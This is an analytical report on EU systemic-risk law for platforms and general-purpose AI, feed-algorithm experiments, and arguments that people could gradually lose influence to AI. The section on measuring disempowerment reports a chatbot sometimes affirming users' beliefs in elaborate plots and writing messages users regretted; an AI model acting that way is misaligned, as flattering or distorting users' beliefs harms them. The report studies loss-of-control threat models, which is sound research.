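Leveson's methods are voluntary for AI companies, but two European Union laws require some companies to look for harms that go beyond single events. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, whose recommendation algorithms are AI systems. The AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but with different meanings.

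### The yearly cycle for large platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The law has no single definition of systemic risk. Instead, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, it has an open-ended list. Article 34 puts the risks in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
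- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, harm to public health or to minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

For the last three groups, companies must consider "actual or foreseeable" effects, so they cannot wait for an incident. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires an assessment at least once a year and before a company launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The company judges how severe and probable each risk is, taking account of its recommendation algorithm, moderation, advertising and use of data. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

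An outside auditor paid by the company checks the work each year. If the auditor finds faults, the company has to correct them and document how it did so, as *Doing Audits Right* (2025) explains. The company then publishes the assessment and the audit, though it may leave out confidential material. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It can fine a company for failing to look properly for a harm, even if nobody has traced an injury to the platform.

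### What the published assessments contain

Between November 22 and December 4, 2024, 19 of the 25 services then under these rules published their assessments for the first time, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024). Some of the assessments were already more than a year old.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that the Commission had not prescribed a method, so each company chose its own. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compared the results for social media. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. A "medium" risk on one service therefore can't be compared with one on another.

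Most of the companies rated each risk twice, once as it would be without safeguards and once with them. These are Meta's ratings for illegal content, where 5 is the worst.

| Illegal content | Facebook, without → with safeguards | Instagram, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of children | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Copyright and similar infringements | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

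The baseline here is a hypothetical Facebook with no safeguards, so almost any moderation looks good by comparison. A regulator would learn more from a comparison with last year, or with a feed that ranks posts differently. The levels also don't measure amounts, so a drop from 5 to 2 could mean half as many victims or a hundredth as many.

The largest omission from the companies' risk assessments was how the design of their services might cause harm. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many companies concentrated on what users post and neglected their own features. TikTok cited a tool that lets minors and parents limit screen time, but neither TikTok nor its auditor considered whether the tool worked. Documents from American lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little.

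*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by Liberties and EPD of how companies' risk reports covered elections and civic debate, found little improvement in the reports published in November 2025. The companies still blamed most risks on "bad actors". They listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures, no measures of results and no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Liberties and EPD are campaign groups that want stricter enforcement, so their scores for each company deserve some caution, but anyone can check whether a report contains a baseline figure. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reached a similar verdict in *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), published by EDRi.

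Even a perfect set of assessments would leave a gap, because each company examines only its own service. Watolla reports that X described itself as operating in a "multi-platform risk environment", and reads this as an attempt to shift responsibility onto bad actors. That reading is fair, but X is right that harm crosses from one service to another. A teenager can watch weight-loss videos on three apps, each showing an amount its owner considers acceptable, and be harmed by the total.

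The European Board for Digital Services, which brings national regulators together, must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks, so it could look at all the services at once. Watolla found that the Board's first overview mostly summarised what companies and campaigners had written. The overview did not compare how common each risk was across services or countries.

### What enforcement has added

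In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Its second fine, in May 2026, was for an inadequate risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the shopping platform had relied on general information about online retail and had failed to examine properly whether its recommendation algorithm spread illegal products.

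The Commission had hired a testing organisation to buy goods on Temu. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous. Temu could have run this simple check of its assessment against outcomes before the Commission did. It has since promised to use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the risk, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports.

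Two other cases show that a company's yearly reports can serve as evidence against it. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) notes that the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". On December 3, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), that risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four yearly assessments. A database of individual scams would not have shown that Meta kept identifying the problem and failing to reduce it.

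In the most ambitious case, the Commission provisionally found on November 6 that TikTok's main feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. Officials deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). They argued that such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. Because the alleged harm is cumulative, no single video would belong in an incident database.

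A simple model shows how a feed could do this. Suppose that 5% of a user's videos are sad, that the user watches sad videos 20% longer than others, and that each update to the feed raises a topic's weight in proportion to viewing time. After n updates,

odds that the next video is sad = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 1.2ⁿ

After 20 updates, the odds are about 2 to 1, so two-thirds of the videos are sad. Real feeds use many other signals, but the model shows why the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. Officials also said tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

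TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*) and can still contest them. The Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Analysing videos provides good evidence of what the feed shows people but weaker evidence that the feed makes them ill, because unhappy people may seek out sad videos and might have found them elsewhere.

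### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

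The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It also has to protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

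- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the provider gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It compares the result with limits it set in advance, and if the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or withholds the model. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and it keeps monitoring the model afterwards.

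| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | The largest platforms and search engines | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Meaning of systemic risk | Four broad groups of harm | Large-scale harm specific to advanced capabilities |
| What they assess | One service, including its design and use | Mostly one model |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | AI Office, and outside evaluators under the Code |
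| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

This duty is narrower than systemic assessment in the ordinary sense, because it mostly requires examining one model at a time. In a hypothetical example, ten providers each release a model with a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a disaster, and each considers that risk acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% a year (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but no provider has to decide whether that total is acceptable. Testing one model also wouldn't reveal that it makes the same mistakes as its rivals. Kim and colleagues had to compare 71 models to discover such shared mistakes.

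The Code also requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it names. Its examples include threats to economic security and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. But a provider has little data on how its customers, competitors and the public will change in response to its model. It can run many tests of whether the model will help with a cyberattack, but few, if any, of whether it will weaken democracy. Providers are therefore likely to assess narrow risks such as cyberattacks better than these broader ones.

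The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened the investigation into OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. These actions are too recent to show whether the assessments make models safer.

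### Experiments on social media feeds

Both laws are based on the assumption that somebody can find out how a system affects society. Social media feeds are the best test of that assumption, because researchers have run experiments on them involving tens of thousands of people.

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when outside academics worked with Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, studied 23,391 consenting Facebook users and 21,373 consenting Instagram users. For three months, randomly chosen participants saw the newest posts first while the rest kept the usual algorithm. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the apps. On Facebook, they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil ones. Their opinions on issues and feelings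 about the other party barely changed.

Other experiments in the project gave similar results. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on attitudes. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid some of about 35,000 users to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote and found that the effect on polarisation was close to zero.

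Small samples do not explain these results. A trial that split 23,391 people into two equal groups would usually detect a difference of 0.04 standard deviations (2.8 × 2 ÷ √23,391), though uneven groups and survey weights made the real estimates less precise. A better objection is that the feed used as the baseline was not quite the usual one. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which cut the share of views going to untrustworthy news by about a quarter.

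*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect in an experiment on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days, it moved those posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes.

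The two sets of results are compatible. Switching to the newest posts changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out, whereas the X experiment targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. Two points is also a small shift, and nobody knows whether it would have lasted.

A third experiment suggests that switching an algorithm off does not undo its effects. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched users between feeds with and without the algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Facebook's users had lived with its algorithm for years before 2020, so removing it for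 three months could not measure the effects it had already had on them.

### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of some people while nearly everyone around them kept the old ones. As in a trial of chatbots, the effects can spread from participants to their friends, which statisticians call interference. For example, if a calmer feed makes someone post less angrily, their followers see fewer angry posts.

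Suppose, for illustration, that a new feed makes a person 1 point warmer towards the other party, and that changing the feeds of all that person's contacts adds 5 points:

warmth = usual level + 1 × (own feed changed) + 5 × (share of contacts whose feeds changed)

The table shows what researchers would find with different designs. In the third row, 80% of each person's contacts live in the same region, and half of all regions get the new feed.

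| Who gets the new feed | Contacts with the new feed, treated group | Contacts with the new feed, comparison group | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand individuals | about 0% | about 0% | 1 point |
| A random half of individuals | 50% | 50% | 1 point |
| A random half of regions | 90% | 10% | 5 points |
| Everyone, compared with no one | 100% | 0% | 6 points |

A trial that randomly assigns individuals would estimate an effect of 1 point even if half the population took part, because both groups would benefit equally from their contacts' new feeds. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would still leave out this indirect effect. The indirect effect could also be negative. If it were −1 in this example, the trial would still estimate 1 point, even though changing everyone's feed would have no net effect.

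Publishers and politicians also react to an algorithm, but only once it reaches a large part of their audience. In internal Facebook documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, one Polish party's staff estimated that a 2018 change to the feed had raised the share of their posts that were negative from half to 80%. This is only one party's account of itself, but an experiment on a few thousand users could not have detected such a shift, because no party would change its posts for so few people.

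### Designs that could show more

The precision of a regional trial depends mainly on the number of regions. If regional averages naturally differ by about 0.1 standard deviations and researchers survey enough people in each region, a trial across the 210 American television markets could detect an effect as small as about 0.04 standard deviations. A trial across the EU's 27 countries could detect only effects of about 0.11 or larger. Even a regional trial would miss a national party's change of strategy, because the party's posts reach both groups of regions.

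Researchers can also vary the share of people treated from place to place. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, which studied help for young job seekers in 235 areas of France. They compared job seekers who got no help in areas where many others did with those in areas where few did, and found that some of the gains came from reducing the chances of those left out. The same design would show how changing some people's feeds affects people whose own feeds stay the same.

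Some changes reach different places at different times without a researcher arranging it, as when Facebook spread through American colleges from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this gradual spread and found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived at their college, a figure that includes effects on students who never joined. However, most of the spread happened before Facebook had a news feed, so the study provides little evidence about recommendation algorithms. If TikTok has to redesign its feed, the Commission could create a much better test by letting the new version start in different countries at different times, in random order.

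Simulation can cover a whole network, including how people respond to one another, but its results depend on how realistic the simulated people are. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a small network whose users were played by a language model. A few accounts came to dominate, and like-minded users clustered together, even without a recommendation algorithm. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme content. This gives regulators a reason not to assume that a simpler feed is safer, though it is weak evidence about how real people would behave.

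### Vague duties and political pressure

Critics have a strong argument that these laws are too vague. Nobody has said how much harm to civic debate is too much, or how to measure it, so a company cannot know in advance whether it has complied. Griffin, in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, treats the management of systemic risk as a political contest among companies, officials and campaigners over what counts as a risk.

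In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton reminded Musk in a public letter of X's duties to limit harmful content under the DSA. The Commission said its president had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. The following year, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee accused the EU of using the law to censor speech worldwide. The letter does not prove that accusation, but it shows how easily an official can use a broad duty to pressure a platform during an election. The danger of such pressure is smaller when officials can check compliance against facts, such as whether a shop sells dangerous chargers.

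Self-assessment is a separate problem because the company that knows most about a service also has the most to lose from a frank report. According to Martin, TikTok had identified in its own assessments some of the problems that the Commission later accused it of failing to analyse properly or prevent. Other companies may conclude that they should write less. The Temu fine discourages this by making superficial assessments expensive too. That deterrent depends on outside testing, without which the Commission could not have known that Temu was underestimating the risk.

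The main defence of the DSA is that it forces companies to disclose information that incident reports would never contain. The published assessments have been disappointing in this respect, and the Knight Georgetown Institute concluded that the first round revealed nothing new about the risks or whether the safeguards worked. Article 40 is more promising. It lets approved researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Liesenfeld, in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, sees this as a way to produce evidence about threats that platforms might pose to society.

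The Facebook experiments show why a legal right to request data matters. They depended on Meta's cooperation, an arrangement that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called "independence by permission". The vagueness of "systemic risk" helps researchers because many subjects qualify. But *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) warns that it can also create difficulties for their requests, and a platform can respond to a request by proposing changes to it.

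Companies already hold some of the best evidence. Martin recounts that Bloomberg obtained an internal TikTok review describing a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of these users was a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death raises the question of whether a company should withhold a safety feature from minors to measure its effect. But where a company has run such a test, regulators would learn far more from the results than from a rating from 1 to 5. The Knight Georgetown Institute recommends that risk assessments include combined results from companies' design experiments. Regulators could require this now and reserve the slower, more expensive regional trials for changes whose effects are likely to spread from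 one user to another.

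## Gradual loss of human influence without any single incident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their economies, governments and cultures as AI takes over more of the work, even if no AI system ever malfunctions or seeks power. If this is right, the worst harm from AI might never appear in an incident database. Average outcomes might also look excellent for a long time, because wealth, health and safety could improve while people's influence declined.

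### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why large institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. For example, a company has to pay wages to get workers, and workers spend their wages, so other companies make what workers want. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

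Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems come to write, recommend and even read most of what circulates, a harmful ideology could outlast its human followers.

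AI could end this dependence because, unlike a loom or a calculator, it may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people. Each replacement would make sense to whoever chose it. A company would cut its costs, a ministry would answer claims faster, and a lonely person would get a patient companion at any hour. Employers would also stop training people for jobs they expected to automate, leaving fewer skilled people to hire later.

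Competition would punish those who refused, though perhaps slowly. Suppose that companies run mostly by AI start with 5% of a market, and that each year their sales grow by a factor 1.1 times that of their rivals. After n years,

odds that a sale goes to an AI-run company = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 1.1ⁿ

These companies would have 12% of the market after 10 years, 48% after 30 and 86% after 50, even if no other company changed its methods. A law binding every company could remove their advantage at any point. But countries compete too, and a country that limited automation might fall behind the others.

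### How the changes reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, the state and culture have on one another can do harm as easily as it can correct problems. Governments regulate companies, for example, but tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but it would leave citizens dependent for money on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

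Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or grow richer but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

The argument is much stronger for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. For relative disempowerment to become absolute, whoever controlled the resources would have to withhold even the small share that people need to live, without anyone being able to stop them. The loss must also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back, and that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either.

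### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh also describes a disaster that builds up slowly, but hers ends with a sudden collapse. She compares two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, as in the thought experiment where an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

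A simple model shows how this could happen without any obvious warning. Suppose that a society suffers one serious shock a year, that the shocks vary in size around an average of 1 (following an exponential distribution), and that society collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience, R. Then

chance of collapse in a given year = e^(−R)

If R is 10, the chance of collapse is about 1 in 22,000, and if R falls to 5, it is about 1 in 150. Halving resilience therefore makes collapse about 150 times as likely, but someone who only recorded the shocks would miss this because they are no larger or more frequent than before.

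Kasirzadeh's own scenario, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true. Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids blacks out large parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

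The most doubtful part is the claim that nobody could recover. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, and connections between countries also help undamaged places send aid to damaged ones.

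Researchers sometimes merge the two arguments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a critical event, which is Kasirzadeh's idea, but illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment in which AI displaces workers. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, humans could lose influence without a critical event, even while the electricity supply keeps working and the economy grows.

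The two dangers call for different remedies. Backup generators and manual controls would make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes less likely but would do little to preserve people's influence. A society where AI handled every emergency superbly might be very resilient and still give people no say. Incident records are also more useful against collapse, since many of the disruptions that weaken society, such as cyberattacks, are incidents. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, so that someone notices when the combined damage approaches a dangerous level.

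### Workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues' claim about the economy is the easiest to check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts American workers' share of business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a different measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income that quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

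Most of the fall in workers' share of business output came before AI could do much skilled work by itself. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. The yearly changes in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) imply that it was about 54.2% in the third quarter of 2024, so almost nine-tenths of the fall since 2000 had already happened by then. The share has since fallen by about 0.75 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 0.4 between 2000 and that quarter.

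Kulveit and colleagues would predict this faster fall, but two years is a short time and there are other explanations. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), thinks the productivity gains behind the falling share mostly predate AI, and attributes them to a decade of automation, capital spending and slower hiring by companies that had hired too many people after the pandemic. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* blames immigration, tax and labour policies for worsening a decades-old trend. Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the latest year, close to the long-run average of 2.2%, so there is little sign yet of a sudden change caused by AI.

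Kulveit and colleagues also say that labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. They use a different dataset from the official series, which has fallen well below the 65% that Hiring Lab reports for the early 1950s. Researchers can use such declines to test the theory. If governments serve people partly because they need people's work, they should already have become less responsive in countries where labour's share has fallen most.

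### Governments that need people less

There is much less evidence about AI in government. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) mentions that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches, but this does not show that AI decides what they argue for. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how humans could lose control. Officials treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI, and their skills decline until they can no longer challenge its decisions. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about much more advanced AI, with no data on whether the process has begun.

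The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a partial counterexample. The families and their supporters eventually exposed the false fraud accusations, so people could still challenge a partly automated decision, though too late for many of the children.

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about governments with the example of states funded by oil revenue, which they say are less responsive because they do not need to tax their citizens. Political scientists disagree about this. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the revenue from foreign companies. Norway was a democracy before it found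 oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers. However, Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers.

### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

Sharma and colleagues provide the best data on whether people let AI make personal judgements for them. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to draft a comment for a public consultation and submit it even though it misstates their view.

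A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They took 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. To protect privacy, software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

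| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
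| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right to believe in elaborate plots against them. Other users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

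These figures are less precise than they look. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the human ratings were spread evenly, random guesses would pass 62.5% of the time. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. On the other hand, the study would miss anyone who came to regret a decision and never told Claude.

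The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it doesn't show how many people are affected. If each conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of severe distortion, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 32% chance of at least one severely distorted conversation that year. If a few troubled users account for most of the cases, the figure for everyone else would be far lower.

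Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The rise also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain it. It could still be due to a change in who left ratings. As Claude improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, leaving a larger proportion of personal conversations in the sample.

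Users were more likely to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than of conversations in general. They approved less often when there were signs that they had acted against their values, probably because many had expressed regret. Training a chatbot on users' approval could therefore make the problem worse, as it can with flattery. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people prefer, it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies overall.

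Even perfect measurements of this kind would not show whether Kulveit and colleagues are right, because someone could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values but still have no job and a vote that changes nothing. Sharma and colleagues accept that the loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* is more permanent and structural. As one possible link, they suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well.

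A chatbot can also gain influence without changing. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how an AI that only gives advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose 1% of its answers are seriously wrong, and the user checks 90% of all answers and catches every error in those. The user then acts on a seriously wrong answer 0.1% of the time. If the user later checks only 10%, that figure rises to 0.9%, even though the answers are no less accurate. Testing single answers before release would not predict this increase.

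### Would owners and voters keep control?

People might lose influence even if they still owned the machines. If AI did all the work, its owners would receive the income and could decide what it produced, but Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership does not protect power when an economy is growing quickly. England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

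The example supports the argument less than it seems to. The aristocrats owned land while the new wealth came from factories, whereas an investor with shares across the whole economy would own part of any new industry. The aristocrats also lost power to other people rather than to machines. Even if ownership protects power, it protects only those who own a lot. Most people own few shares, so they could lose their influence to a small group of very rich people, which seems more likely than everyone losing it to AI.

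Voting is a better safeguard for most people. Retired people do little paid work and often depend on the state for their income, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Votes can evidently give people power after their labour no longer does. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that the government still needs those workers. A government that needed nobody's labour and could use AI to put down protests would have less to fear from ignoring an election. Nobody knows how well democracy would work under those conditions.

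### Would institutions adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Both accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out those that would slow the process, such as strikes, new laws and political movements. In the 1810s English textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also thinks that countries with different institutions will adopt AI in different ways, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

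This is a sound criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that it would weaken as people lost their leverage. A strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers, so people would have to act before AI could replace most of them. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to expect adaptation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work.

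Narayanan and Kapoor restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also want to reform institutions, and say resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and should become central.

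Critics have replied that AI is already spreading faster than this view allows. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individual workers adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions, even in cautious professions such as medicine. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

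The argument that change will be slow is a good reply to people who expect a sudden AI takeover, but it does not refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, which assumes that change is gradual. Slow change does give institutions more time to respond, though it also matters how they use that time. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits, for example by asking whether computer simulation could make drug testing faster. Replacing a slow laboratory test would not reduce people's influence, but some bottlenecks exist because a person has to give approval. Replacing slow human reviewers with AI may save lives while also taking one more decision away from people.

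### Could AI represent people?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. This could improve on the present, because hardly anyone has time to read a long bill or attend a planning hearing, and a delegate could do both for everyone.

AI delegates would preserve people's influence only if they were faithful and their mistakes were independent. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people favour a law, and that each person's delegate votes the wrong way 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the law gets about 580 votes, give or take 9, and almost always passes. If all the delegates run on the same model and make their errors together, the law fails one time in ten. People may also choose delegates that flatter them over ones that serve them well.

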